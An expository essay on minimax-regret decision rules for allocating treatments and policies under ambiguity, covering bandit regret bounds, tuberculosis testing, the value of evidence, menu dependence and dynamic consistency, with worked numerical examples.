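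This proposal loses part of the by-product because patients outside the trial would get the drug through ordinary sales. Those who bought it might differ from those who didn't, so comparing the two groups would not reliably show the drug's effect. Manski thinks that randomly allocating all patients is unrealistic in the United States but could be feasible in a country with a single public health system. He has since suggested Britain's National Health Service and the US Military Health System as places to use the adaptive procedure.

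The main reason to divide a whole population is to limit the loss while slow outcomes are still coming in. The evidence alone does not justify it. In the earlier example, a trial of B on ten patients provided more than four fifths of the value of full knowledge, and a few hundred would provide nearly all of it. Treating a million more adds little to what the planner knows about the average, though it can reveal rare side effects or differences between kinds of patients.

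### Bandit methods pay for evidence

Researchers in statistics and computer science study a similar problem called the *multi-armed bandit*, in which a gambler must choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each play earns money and gives information about the machine. In the medical version, patients arrive one at a time or in small batches, and the planner wants to give the worse treatment to as few of them as possible. *Optimal sequential treatment allocation* (2017) connects this work to the economics of treatment choice and allows for delays before the planner sees the results.

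Bandit methods usually judge a policy by its *cumulative regret*, the total shortfall over everyone treated. In *Functional Sequential Treatment Allocation* (2018), every person who does not get the best treatment adds to this total, and *Functional Sequential Treatment Allocation with Covariates* (2020) specifies that later successes cannot cancel earlier mistakes. A policy can still trade more regret now for less later by giving some patients a treatment that currently looks worse, if the information is likely to help enough later patients.

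One common method always picks the treatment with the highest plausible value. Suppose the evidence so far puts B between 0.2 and 0.52, while A is known to yield 0.5. Because 0.52 is higher than 0.5, this method would give every patient B until B's upper limit fell below 0.5. Adaptive minimax regret would give B to only about 6 percent of the next group. At that rate, a clinic with 16 patients a year would try B on one of them. The share would be the same whether the clinic expected to close next year or to treat thousands more people. A bandit method designed for a long horizon would collect evidence faster, but would put early patients at greater risk of getting the worse treatment.

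The basic result on bandits shows how small the total loss can be. For K treatments, n patients and outcomes between 0 and 1, the lowest achievable worst-case cumulative regret is

a constant × √(K × n)

Peter Auer and colleagues proved in 2002 that no policy can improve on this rate, and Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck found a policy in 2009 that achieves it. The reason for the square root is easiest to see with two treatments whose success rates differ by d:

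1. Telling the treatments apart takes roughly 1/d² patients. Each one who gets the worse treatment loses d on average, so learning costs roughly d × 1/d² = 1/d. This is small when d is large.
2. If d is very small, n patients may not be enough to tell the treatments apart. The planner could then choose wrongly for all of them, but the total loss is at most n × d.
3. The worst case lies where these two amounts are equal, at a difference of about 1/√n. The total loss is then about √n.

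For two treatments and 10,000 patients, √(K × n) is about 141, so leaving aside the constant, the planner would lose about 141 recoveries, or 1.4 per 100 patients. With 40,000 patients, the total loss doubles, but the loss per 100 patients halves to 0.7. If the planner keeps learning, the average loss therefore approaches zero as the number of patients grows. If the planner permanently adopts the worse treatment, the loss per patient stays the same and the total grows in proportion to n.

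The square-root bound assumes that sampling error is the only obstacle, so the planner could always identify the better treatment with enough patients. *Functional Sequential Treatment Allocation with Covariates* considers patients who differ in characteristics such as age. It proves that if there is no limit on how outcomes can vary with these characteristics, every policy has a worst-case regret that grows in proportion to n. Results for 30-year-olds would then be no guide to treating 31-year-olds, and no amount of experimentation would help with the next new kind of patient. Missing outcomes cause a similar problem, since B's range may never narrow if the planner keeps losing track of most patients.

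### Testing and treating tuberculosis

Cassidy and Manski (2019) apply adaptive minimax regret to tuberculosis. In 2010 the World Health Organization endorsed a new test for the disease, called Xpert. In trials, it was faster and more accurate than the usual method, examining sputum under a microscope. But later trials found that introducing it did not reduce illness or deaths.

A clinician must decide whether to test a patient, and whether to prescribe antibiotics with or without a result. If the chance that the patient has tuberculosis is above some threshold, treatment is better than waiting. The threshold is

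harm of treating a healthy patient / (harm of treating a healthy patient + benefit of treating an ill one)

For example, if treatment lowers a healthy patient's welfare by 1 unit and raises an ill patient's by 9, the threshold is 10 percent. A test can improve treatment only if the chance of illness is below the threshold after a negative result and above it after a positive one. Even then, testing is worthwhile only if its benefit exceeds its cost. In their summary for the Center for Global Development's *Managing “Deep” Uncertainty in Global Health*, Cassidy and Manski say that treating some patients without testing may be best. A more accurate test would not change what happens to these patients, which may partly explain the disappointing trials. A separate Center for Global Development commentary gives the more practical reason that Xpert needs constant electricity and air conditioning,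 and performed much worse in ordinary use than in early trials.

Clinicians often don't know how likely a patient is to be ill. Studies report how common tuberculosis is in broad groups, but a clinician also sees a patient's age, history and symptoms. Cassidy and Manski illustrate this problem with data on patients in Cape Town. They propose that clinicians choose at random which similar patients to test and which to treat.

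Suppose that for one such group the chance of illness is between 5 and 25 percent, and the threshold is 10 percent. Under minimax regret, the clinician treats 75 percent of the untested patients, because three quarters of the range lies above the threshold. If the chance of illness is between 2 and 12 percent after a negative test and between 50 and 90 percent after a positive one, the clinician would treat 20 percent of patients who test negative and everyone who tests positive.

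Cassidy and Manski apply minimax regret separately to four decisions: whether to test, whether to treat without testing, whether to treat after a positive result, and whether to treat after a negative result. Manski calls this piecemeal approach realistic when different clinicians make these decisions. It is also much simpler than finding the best plan for all four together, but it does not necessarily minimise the largest regret of the whole process.

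Random testing shows how often each result occurs, and following the patients shows how often each result is right. If response to treatment stays the same and clinicians eventually find out who was ill, they will learn enough to choose the best policy. The evidence resembles that from a randomised trial but could come from far more patients. In the example, however, a quarter of the untested patients would go without antibiotics even though up to a quarter of them might have a deadly disease. Clinicians who are free to treat everyone may find this harder to accept than the formula implies.

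### When the status quo has a veto

So far, a single planner has made every decision. Many real decisions need a vote or an agreement, and the rules often favour the existing policy. In *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, Manski points out that such rules can prevent a society from learning whether new policies are better. He extends adaptive diversification to voting and to negotiation between two parties.

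An example shows how much can depend on whether people vote on a share or on all or nothing. Suppose A is the existing policy and yields 0.5. Three parties with equal numbers of votes all use minimax regret but disagree about B's range:

| Party | Range for B | Preferred share for B | Largest share it would accept instead of A for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.2 to 0.9 | 57% | 100% |
| Centre | 0.1 to 0.8 | 43% | 75% |
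| Right | 0 to 0.7 | 29% | 40% |

If the only choices are A for everyone and B for everyone, Centre and Right vote for A. Nobody tries B, so the parties have no new evidence to change their minds at the next vote. If they can vote on the share of people who get B, a majority will support 43 percent, since Left wants more and Right wants less. Even if every party has a veto, they can agree on any share up to 40 percent. Left and Right negotiating alone would settle between 29 and 40 percent, because both prefer 29 percent to anything lower and Right would refuse anything above 40 percent.

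Any of these agreements would produce results that all the parties could see. But if a party with a veto were certain that B could not be better than A, it would reject every share and block the evidence that might prove it wrong. A party that benefits from the existing policy might do the same even if it suspected that B was better for everyone else.

### Conditions for learning

The planner must see informative results early enough to use them. In another of Manski's examples, a $5,000 treatment for a chronic disease adds an average of 0.29 years of healthy life over two decades. If a healthy year is worth $10,000, the benefit is worth $2,900, so the treatment is not worthwhile. But the planner needs 18 years of results to be sure of this, and gives the treatment to more than half of each of the first 16 yearly groups. The share rises to 74 percent in year 12, after two years of good results.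 If the results never show whether the treatment is worthwhile, adaptive minimax regret permanently limits it to part of each group. Manski considers this sensible in principle but doubts that drug companies and patients would accept a permanent limit on sales.

Later groups must also respond to treatment in the same way as earlier ones. If they might not, the planner has to widen the range again. Suppose the results put B between 0.55 and 0.65, but its effect could change by up to 0.1 before the next group arrives. The range for that group is then 0.45 to 0.75, and the planner should give B to only 83 percent of the group rather than to everyone. The effect could change because bacteria become resistant to a drug or because a new kind of patient arrives. Old results then gradually lose their value, and the planner has to keep learning.

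Decisions must be reversible as well. Suppose a planner treating ten groups in turn can expand B but never withdraw it, so every later group must have at least as large a share of B as the first. The first group's results will reveal B's value. If adaptive minimax regret gives B to 57 percent of the first group and B turns out to be worth 0.2, the ten groups lose 1.71 in total. A planner who took all ten groups into account would start with about 12 percent and could lose at most 0.35. The adaptive procedure starts with a larger share because it is applied to one group at a time, without accounting for how the first choice limits later ones.

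## When does minimax regret ignore evidence too?

A planner who uses minimax regret can also place no value on relevant evidence when it does not help distinguish the states in which the planner could lose most. Savage presented ultrapessimism as a fault of maximin that minimax regret avoids. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, argues that minimax regret has the same fault.

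### A test for the wrong state

Suppose two new policies, again called A and B, have the following results in three possible states:

| State | Welfare under A | Welfare under B | Regret if everyone gets A | Regret if everyone gets B | Regret of an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B much better | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A slightly better | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

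Under minimax regret, the planner divides people equally, which limits regret to 0.5. A perfect test that reveals only whether A is slightly better would not lower this maximum. If A is slightly better, the planner gives everyone A and has no regret. If it isn't, either policy could still be much better, so the planner divides people equally and regret could still reach 0.5. The test therefore has no value in advance, and the planner would refuse it if it lowered welfare by even 0.001.

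An expected-welfare planner might benefit from the same test. Suppose this planner assigns a 30 percent probability to A being much better, 40 percent to B being much better, and 30 percent to A being slightly better. Without the test, the planner gives everyone B. The test lets the planner switch to A when A is slightly better, which raises expected welfare by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

A maximin planner would pay for the test too. Without it, the planner can guarantee at most about 0.417, by giving B to 42 percent of people. With it, the planner can guarantee 0.5 by choosing A if A is slightly better and B otherwise. Parmigiani also begins with an example in which minimax regret is ultrapessimistic and maximin is not.

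The minimax-regret planner can still use the test if it is free. Giving everyone A when A is slightly better removes a regret of 0.1 in that state and adds none in the others, so it weakly dominates an even split. Unlike the ladder test under maximin, this test stays useful even if it is quite unreliable. Suppose it gives an alarm 90 percent of the time when A is slightly better and 10 percent of the time in each of the other two states. The planner can give everyone A after an alarm, and otherwise give B to about 56 percent of people. In the two states with large differences, half the people still get B on average, so the largest regret stays at 0.5. When A is slightly better, regret falls from 0.1 to about 0.01.

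The test can also have value when combined with other evidence. Suppose another test reveals only whether A is much better. On its own, this second test is worth about 0.333, because its less helpful result leaves a maximum regret of 0.167. Adding the test for whether A is slightly better would remove that 0.167. A planner who assessed the two tests separately would reject one of them, even though the pair is worth 0.5.

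### Why three states are enough

Parmigiani considers problems with two final actions and finitely many states, in which the planner can buy observations before acting. For every table of results with at least three states, there is some experiment for which the minimax rule is ultrapessimistic. This theorem holds whether the table gives welfare or regret, so it applies to both maximin and minimax regret.

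For minimax regret, a short argument shows how to find such an experiment:

1. Without evidence, the largest regret depends only on M(A) and M(B), the most by which each policy can beat the other. Each of these occurs in some state.
2. Suppose an experiment produces each result equally often in those two states. Any plan based on it then gives B to the same average share of people, q, in both.
3. Regret is q × M(A) in one of the states and (1 − q) × M(B) in the other. These are the same amounts that the planner faces without the experiment, so the largest regret cannot fall.

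Such an experiment would reveal nothing if there were only two states, so it needs a third to provide relevant information. The same reasoning applies to maximin because, with two policies, the highest welfare a planner can guarantee also depends on at most two states.

### Sadler's reply

Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, argues that these experiments are a weaker objection to minimax regret than they first appear. If a minimax-regret planner does not know which policy is best, there is always some possible experiment they would pay for, because full knowledge would remove all their regret. In some cases, such as Savage's ladder, a maximin planner would not pay for any experiment.

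This shows that minimax regret never makes all conceivable evidence worthless when the best policy is in doubt. But the experiment the planner would pay for may be impossible to run, in which case the planner may still place no value on any available study.

Sadler adds that an expected-welfare planner would also refuse to pay for some relevant experiments. In the original choice, A yields 0.5 and B yields either 0.2 or 0.9. Suppose the planner is 90 percent sure that B yields 0.9, and a study would give a bad result 10 percent of the time if B yields 0.9 and 60 percent of the time if B yields 0.2. After a bad result, the planner would still be 60 percent sure that B yields 0.9, which is above the break-even point of 43 percent. The planner would therefore adopt B whatever the result, and would pay nothing for the study.

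The two planners refuse evidence for different reasons, however. The expected-welfare planner turns down the study because no result would change the choice. In the three-state example, the minimax-regret planner won't pay for the test, even though a result showing that A was slightly better would lead the planner to switch from an even split to A and make people better off. Sadler's comparison shows that refusing relevant evidence is not always a mistake, but it does not justify this refusal.

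How much the theorem matters in practice depends on how often real evidence is uninformative about the crucial difference. Montiel Olea and colleagues think maximin is more exposed to this problem in realistic decisions, because in a series of results, from Canner in 1970 to Yata in 2021, minimax-regret planners do use their data. An ordinary trial compares two treatments directly, so it probably gives some information about which one is much better. But it may give none if some of the people who will be treated could not have taken part.

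### When some people cannot be studied

In *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, Stoye (2007) considers a trial that represents only a share p of the population. For example, the trial might rely on volunteers, and people who don't volunteer might respond differently. The planner knows p but nothing about how the rest of the population responds. Outcomes are either success or failure.

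Suppose first that p is at most one half. The planner can then minimise the largest regret by giving treatment B to this share of people:

½ + [p / (2(1 − p))] × (B's success rate in the trial − A's success rate in the trial)

This is the earlier formula for dividing people between two policies, with the trial results in place of the true success rates. To see how well the planner does, let d be the true difference between the treatments among people the trial represents, and suppose that B is better overall.

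1. B's advantage across the whole population is at most p × d + (1 − p), which it reaches if B works for everyone outside the trial's reach and A works for none of them.
2. On average, the share of people who get A is ½ − p × d / (2(1 − p)).
3. Regret is the product of these two amounts, (1 − p)/2 − p² × d² / (2(1 − p)).

Regret is highest, at (1 − p)/2, when d is zero. The treatments then work equally well among the people whom the trial represents, so any difference in the trial results is due to chance, and a larger trial would only confirm the tie. As in Parmigiani's theorem, the evidence cannot distinguish between the worst states, because everyone whom the trial does not represent could do better on A or on B without affecting the results.

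The size of the sample therefore makes no difference when p is one half or less. If p is one half, the planner can assign a single patient to A or B by tossing a coin. The planner then gives everyone B if the patient recovers on B or fails to recover on A, and gives everyone A otherwise. This cuts the largest regret from 0.5 to 0.25, and testing more patients could not reduce it further.

When the trial represents more than half the population, additional patients are useful up to a point. Beyond that point their value is exactly zero. Stoye's formula gives the following numbers for trials that assign patients by coin toss:

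| Share of the population the trial cannot represent | Patients after which more are worth nothing | Largest regret that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 15,400 | 0.005 |
| 5% | 567 | 0.025 |
| 10% | 127 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 25 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.25 |

In smaller trials, the planner can ignore the missing people and adopt the treatment that did better, because sampling error is the bigger problem. In larger trials, the planner should sometimes divide people between the treatments instead. If the planner kept adopting the winner with 10 percent of people out of reach, the largest regret would rise from 0.05 with 127 patients to about 0.06 with 1,000 and 0.08 with 10,000. This is because a very precise trial can detect a tiny advantage for one treatment, and the planner would then give that treatment to everyone, including people for whom it might be much worse.

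A planner who doesn't know p minimises maximum regret by assuming its lowest possible value. If that value is zero, the best plan is an even split whatever the trial shows. Any plan that favoured the more successful treatment would risk a regret above 0.5, because trial patients might respond in the opposite way to everyone else. Stoye calls this unsettling and concludes that no-data rules may not be the best argument for preferring minimax regret to maximin.

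The planner can avoid this result by making a fairly weak assumption. If the planner assumes, for example, that at least 20 percent of people respond like the trial patients, the data reduce the largest regret from 0.5 to 0.4. The data have value only if the planner can defend some such minimum.

A planner can also ignore evidence about other kinds of patients. Suppose a trial records a characteristic such as sex, and the planner allows that men's and women's responses may be unrelated. Stoye shows that the planner can then minimise the largest regret by using only the men's results to treat men and only the women's results to treat women. If a trial enrolled 500 men and no women, the planner would divide women equally between the treatments even if every man on B had recovered and no man on A had. To use the men's results for women, the planner would have to assume some limit on how much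 the two groups' responses can differ.

### Many optimal rules

A planner who does set such a limit may instead find that minimax regret no longer gives a single answer. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) describe a simple case in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*. A study estimates a policy's effect in one place, with a standard error of σ, and the planner must decide whether to adopt the policy somewhere else, where the effect could be higher or lower by up to k. If k is less than √(π/2) × σ (about 1.25σ), the only minimax-regret rule is to adopt the policy when the estimate is positive. If k is larger, infinitely many rules are optimal.

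Montiel Olea and colleagues draw on an empirical study to give figures for the earlier example of a policy that other countries have already tried. The effect at home could differ from the effect in the most similar country by up to 18.75, and the estimate from that country has a standard error of 3.9. The ambiguity is therefore well above the threshold of 4.9.

In the worst case, the true effect in the other country is zero, and the effect at home is either 18.75 or −18.75. The planner can do no better than divide people equally, so the largest regret is half of 18.75, or about 9.4. This figure is the same for any standard error below about 15, so a study with roughly one fifteenth as many observations would have given the same largest regret.

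The optimal rules that Montiel Olea and colleagues derive for this case also ignore every country except the most similar one. Another country in the example is almost as similar, with a possible difference of 19.75 instead of 18.75, and its estimate is more precise, with a standard error of 2.4. The planner can still ignore it without increasing maximum regret. In the worst case, both countries have a true effect of zero, so neither estimate helps the planner tell whether the effect at home is positive or negative.

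Two of the optimal rules are:

- **The gradual rule.** The share of people who get the policy rises smoothly with the estimate but never quite reaches 0 or 100 percent. It is Φ(estimate/14.4), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.
- **The least randomising rule.** The share rises in a straight line from 0 percent at an estimate of −18.75 to 100 percent at 18.75. Outside that range, the planner treats everyone the same way.

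If the estimate is 10, the planner gives the policy to 76 percent of people under the gradual rule and 77 percent under the least randomising rule. If the estimate is 20, the shares are 92 percent and 100 percent. Any weighted average of the two rules is also optimal, so there are infinitely many optimal rules.

In the three-state example, the planner could break the tie by rejecting weakly dominated plans, but that doesn't work here. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that when the data can leave it uncertain which policy is better, no decision rule is weakly dominated, including one that ignores the estimates and tosses a coin. Giving more people the new policy after certain results helps if the policy is beneficial at home and does harm otherwise, and the same results could arise in either case.

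They therefore compare rules in more detail, by finding the largest regret for each possible true effect in the most similar country. With the figures above, the results are:

| True effect in the most similar country | Ignore the data and divide equally | Gradual rule | Least randomising rule | Adopt if the estimate is positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 12.4 |
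| 10 | 14.4 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| 20 | 19.4 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 30 | 24.4 | 1.1 | 0.003 | 0.0 |

The lowest regret from ignoring the data, 9.4, equals the highest regret under either optimal rule. So using the estimate the planner already has makes a large difference in most states, even though a more precise estimate would not lower the largest regret. The least randomising rule also does better than the gradual rule at every true effect except zero. The largest regret, which is the single figure that minimax regret minimises, reflects neither difference.

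Montiel Olea and colleagues say that having many optimal rules is not much of a problem for a planner who cares only about the largest regret, who is indifferent between them, but that it makes decisions harder to explain to policymakers. They suggest choosing the rule that divides people least often, because dividing can be inconvenient and may seem unfair. They prove that, within a broad and fairly natural class of optimal rules, only the straight-line rule does this. When this rule divides people, the estimated range of effects at home always includes zero.

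This rule also shows how much possible bias a planner can tolerate before hedging. Suppose an estimate is one standard error above zero, so a bias of more than one standard error could mean the policy is harmful. Under minimax regret, the planner would still give the policy to everyone as long as the bias could not exceed about 1.46 standard errors. If the estimate were two standard errors above zero, the limit would be about 2.1 standard errors.

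### When the goal is a quantile

The results so far judge policies by their average outcome. A planner might care about a *quantile* instead, such as median income or the survival time that 90% of patients exceed. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov, 2023) defines regret as the gap between the best achievable quantile and the quantile that a decision rule delivers. Its January 2026 revision shows that if outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and a trial tests both treatments, every rule has a largest regret of 1, for any sample size and any quantile except the maximum. All rules are therefore optimal under minimax regret, including one that always picks the treatment that did worse in the trial.

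A tiny change in probabilities can move a quantile from one extreme to the other. Suppose nobody recovers on B and 50.01 percent of patients recover on A. If recovery counts as 1 and non-recovery as 0, the median outcome is 1 on A and 0 on B. The planner tries each treatment on ten patients, adopts the one that does better, and tosses a coin if they tie. A tie occurs only if none of the ten patients on A recovers, so the planner adopts B about once in 2,000 trials. This lowers a future patient's chance of recovery to 49.99 percent, which makes the median outcome 0 and the regret 1, although the average recovery rate has fallen by only about 0.02 percentage points. A larger trial would not help, because A's true recovery rate could be even closer to 50 percent.

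The results are more definite when the planner already knows the quantile for the old treatment and tests only the new one. If that quantile is above 0.5, the only minimax-regret rule is to keep the old treatment regardless of the trial results. If it is below 0.5, always adopting the new treatment is optimal, even if every patient in the trial did badly on it. At exactly 0.5, every rule is optimal.

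These results depend on how the planner combines the luck of the trial with the luck of the individual patient. Guggenberger and colleagues pool the two before finding the quantile, which they consider natural for someone making a single choice, such as a traveller picking a hotel from other guests' ratings. A planner could instead find the median outcome after each possible trial result and then average those medians. In the example above, regret would then be about 0.001 instead of 1. Guggenberger and colleagues discuss this alternative and don't argue that either measure is better in general, but they note that exact rules for the alternatives are not generally available. For an agency that will treat a large population on the basis of one trial, averaging the medians seems the better measure, because almost every possible trial would lead the agency to adopt A, and most of its patients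 would then recover.

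## Is a rule that depends on the available options coherent?

Under minimax regret, the choice between two policies can depend on a third policy that the planner doesn't adopt. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. Regret is the shortfall from the best available policy, so adding a policy that would be best in some state increases the regret of every other policy in that state. This can change which of them has the smallest maximum regret.

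### A reversal

Suppose the planner must choose one policy for everyone and there are two possible states. At first only A and B are available. Then someone proposes C.

| Policy | Welfare in state 1 | Welfare in state 2 | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 12 | – | 10 |

Without C, the planner picks A. Adding C raises the best achievable welfare in state 2 from 5 to 12, so the regret of both A and B in that state rises by 7. A's largest regret was already in state 2, so it rises by 7 too. B's largest regret was 6, in state 1, and is now 7, in state 2. The planner therefore switches to B, although A and B would yield the same welfare as before and neither state has become more plausible. Savage compared this to telling a butcher that, because he has geese, you will take a duck instead of a chicken.

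A planner who can divide people between the policies would not choose B here. Giving half the people A and half C yields 5 in state 1 and 6 in state 2, which is better than B in both states. But reversals can still occur when the planner can divide people. Without C, this planner gives B to 45 percent of people and A to the rest. If C were available and yielded −4 in state 1 and 11 in state 2, the planner would give B to everyone, even though nobody would get C.

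A new policy has this effect only if it would be the best one in some state, because otherwise it leaves every regret unchanged. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that minimax regret therefore rules out the decoy effect, in which shoppers become keener on a product when a shop also stocks a plainly inferior version.

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option with the lowest cost in some scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds an alternative that is extremely good in that scenario and terrible in the others. Every existing option then has its largest regret in that scenario, so the option with the lowest cost there has the smallest maximum regret. Whoever lists the options can therefore steer the decision by adding one that nobody will adopt.

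### What each rule gives up

Chernoff's requirement, called *independence of irrelevant alternatives* or menu independence, is that the ranking of two options should not depend on which others are available. Maximin meets it because it scores each option by its own lowest welfare, so it picks B in the example with or without C. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that no single ranking can describe the choices of a planner who minimises regret, because the order of two options can change with the menu.

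Maximin breaks a different requirement, the *independence axiom* of expected utility theory. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the planner's choice or a fixed policy H takes effect. Under the axiom, adding the toss should not change the choice. Without the toss, maximin picks B over A. But if H yields 0 in state 1 and 10 in state 2, choosing A with the toss gives expected welfare of 5 in both states, while choosing B gives 2 and 7.5. Maximin therefore switches to A. The toss halves every regret, so minimax regret picks A in both cases.

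The mathematician John Milnor compared such rules by their axioms in *Games Against Nature*, a 1951 study for the RAND Corporation that he published in 1954. Puppe and Schlag (2006) build on his results in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*. They list six requirements that both maximin and minimax regret meet. For example, an option that is better in every state must rank higher, and the labels of the states must not matter. Among rules that meet all six, only maximin also satisfies menu independence and a weak form of the independence axiom, and only minimax regret also satisfies the full independence axiom and a weak form of menu independence. Under this weak form, a new option can change the ranking of the existing options only if it would be the best in some state.

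Chernoff's own axioms led him to a third rule for problems with finitely many states: treat every state as equally likely. It meets both requirements that divide maximin and minimax regret, but it depends on how finely the planner describes the states. In the example, A averages 5 and B averages 4.5. If the planner splits state 2 into two versions with identical results, A's average falls to 3.3 and B's rises to 4.7.

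| Requirement | Equal odds | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other available options do not affect the ranking of two options | Yes | No effect, so yes | No |
| A chance that the choice will not take effect does not change it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Splitting a state into identical versions changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes |

A planner with a credible probability for each state can meet all three requirements by maximising expected welfare. Minimising expected regret leads to the same choices, so menu dependence arises only when the planner has no single set of probabilities. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, accordingly treats violations of menu independence as the behavioural sign that a person faces ambiguity. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, lists eight desirable properties that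 no common rule fully satisfies. An iterated version of minimax regret has all eight, but only under certain conditions.

### Adding an experiment to the menu

An experiment also gives the planner a new option, which is to run it and act on the result, but adding this option cannot reverse the ranking of existing policies. The experiment only helps the planner choose among those policies, so it doesn't raise the best achievable welfare in any state, whatever it costs. The regret of every existing policy therefore stays the same.

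Suppose only A and B are available and running a perfect test lowers welfare by 1 unit. The test then yields 9 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, so its largest regret is 1 and the planner runs it. If the test lowers welfare by 5.5 units, its largest regret is 5.5 and the planner picks A, as before. The research proposals a funder rejects therefore don't change the order of the others. This would not hold if the research could produce a new policy, such as a vaccine, or if taking part in it made people better off than any existing policy would.

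Adding a policy can change the value of an experiment. Under minimax regret, a perfect test is worth 5 when only A and B are available and 7 once C is added. If the new policy instead yielded 8 and 4 in the two states, the test would be worth only 2, because that policy is never far from the best. Adding C also raises the value of the test under other rules, from 1 to 6 under maximin and from 2.5 to 5 for an expected-welfare planner who thinks the two states equally likely.

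*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) gives an example in which a new policy seems to make evidence not worth gathering. A delivery robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes has fallen downstairs and broken either one or ten of them. Continuing yields 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are, while going back yields 0. Checking the cupcakes first lowers the payoff by 4,999. Under minimax regret, the robot checks, because its largest possible regret is then 4,999, compared with 10,000 if it continues or goes back without checking.

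Halpern and Leung then add an option with twice the gains and losses of continuing. The largest regret from checking rises to 14,999, while the largest regret from continuing stays at 10,000, so the robot continues without checking. But they assume that a robot that checks can only continue or go back afterwards. If it could also take the new option after finding one broken cupcake, its largest regret from checking would again be 4,999. The planner should therefore revise the plans for using evidence whenever a new option becomes available.

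### Plans the planner later abandons

Options also disappear over time as earlier decisions rule them out. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, consider a student with an exam in two days who doesn't know whether it will be hard. The following numbers fit their example:

| Plan | Welfare if the exam is hard | Welfare if it is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 25 | 0 |
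| Play, then study | 10 | 10 |
| Play both days | 5 | 20 |

On the first day, playing and then studying has a largest regret of 15, compared with 20 for each of the other plans. The student therefore plays, intending to study the next day. By then it is too late to study on both days. If the student compares only the two remaining plans, the largest regret is 10 for studying and 5 for playing, so the student plays again. If the student still counts the lost option, the largest regret is 15 for studying and 20 for playing, so the student studies as planned.

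The student has learned nothing about the exam in the meantime. Halpern and Leung prove that a planner who gets no new information and keeps counting forgone options will never reverse a plan in this way. The objection to counting these options is that an option no longer available should not influence a current choice. But planners who minimise regret without counting them may undermine their own plans.

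Counting forgone options does not always prevent reversals once new information arrives. Halpern and Leung give conditions on the planner's beliefs that do prevent them. They also report a result by the economist Takashi Hayashi that a planner who ignores forgone options can avoid reversals only by acting, after the first period, as if certain of a single set of probabilities.

This matters for research because a study's value depends on the planner using the results as planned. In the earlier ten-patient trial, A yields 0.5 and B yields between 0.2 and 0.9. The minimax-regret plan is to adopt B if more than five patients recover. But no result would rule out any value of B in that range. A planner who reapplied minimax regret after the trial would therefore give B to 57 percent of people whatever the result, the same share as without a trial.

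The planner could instead drop values of B outside a 95 percent confidence interval before reapplying the rule. Halpern and Leung (2018) propose another approach, *weighted regret*, in which the planner multiplies the regret in each state by a weight between 0 and 1. If all the weights start at 1, a state's weight after the data arrive is the probability of those data in that state, divided by their highest probability in any state. For example, eight recoveries out of ten are about 3.5 percent as probable if B's true rate is 0.4 as if it is 0.8, so a regret of 0.1 at a rate of 0.4 counts as 0.0035.

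| What the planner does after the trial | Share given B if six recover | Share given B if eight recover | Largest regret, judged in advance | Value of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the original plan | 100% | 100% | 0.027 | 0.144 |
| Minimises weighted regret | 78% | 99% | 0.034 | 0.137 |
| Drops values outside the 95% interval | 61% | 88% | 0.060 | 0.111 |
| Reapplies the rule to the full range | 57% | 57% | 0.171 | 0 |

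A planner who expects to use weighted regret therefore keeps most of the trial's value without having to commit to a plan, but one who expects to reapply the rule to the full range should not pay for the trial.

Sticking to the original plan can also produce choices that are hard to defend. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* considers a trial that assigns 1,100 patients to two treatments by coin toss. By chance, 1,000 get the old treatment and 550 of them recover, while 100 get the new one and 99 recover. Under the minimax-regret rule given earlier for coin-toss trials, the planner adds successes on the new treatment to failures on the old one and gets 99 + 450 = 549. This is just under half of 1,100, so the planner keeps the treatment with a 55 percent recovery rate and rejects the one with 99 percent.

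Coin tosses would almost never divide patients so unevenly, so this mistake barely affects the rule's average performance. Milder cases are more common. If 468 of 520 patients recover on the old treatment and 446 of 480 on the new one, the total is 498 and the planner keeps the old treatment, although the new one's recovery rate was about three percentage points higher.

The paper proposes a criterion that avoids such conflicts. The planner works out the worst case after each possible result, using for example only the states inside a confidence interval, and then averages these worst cases across the results. The plan that is best before the study is then also best after each result. The planner needs probabilities for the results of the study, but not for the underlying states. A development economist might have these for a cash-transfer programme from earlier studies. But the value of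 the study would depend on those probabilities.

### Which extreme states to admit

Adding an extreme state can change the choice as much as adding a policy. If B's lowest possible value were 0 instead of 0.2, the planner would give B to 44 percent of people instead of 57 percent, and full knowledge would be worth 0.222 instead of 0.171. Someone who wants more research can therefore make it seem more valuable by arguing for a more extreme state in which the policies differ greatly.

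An extreme state in which the policies do equally well has no such effect, because both policies have zero regret there. Under maximin, such a state can leave the planner indifferent between the policies, as in the earlier example of two treatments that might both cure nobody.

Savage describes a paper-napkin manufacturer who must decide how much to spend on quality control without knowing how the public will react to different levels of quality. If the manufacturer cannot study the public's reaction, Savage says, strictly applying the minimax rule "would remove him from the paper-napkin business." Savage thought that firms in practice use personal probabilities for the public's reaction, and increasingly use methods such as minimax for the quality of the product.

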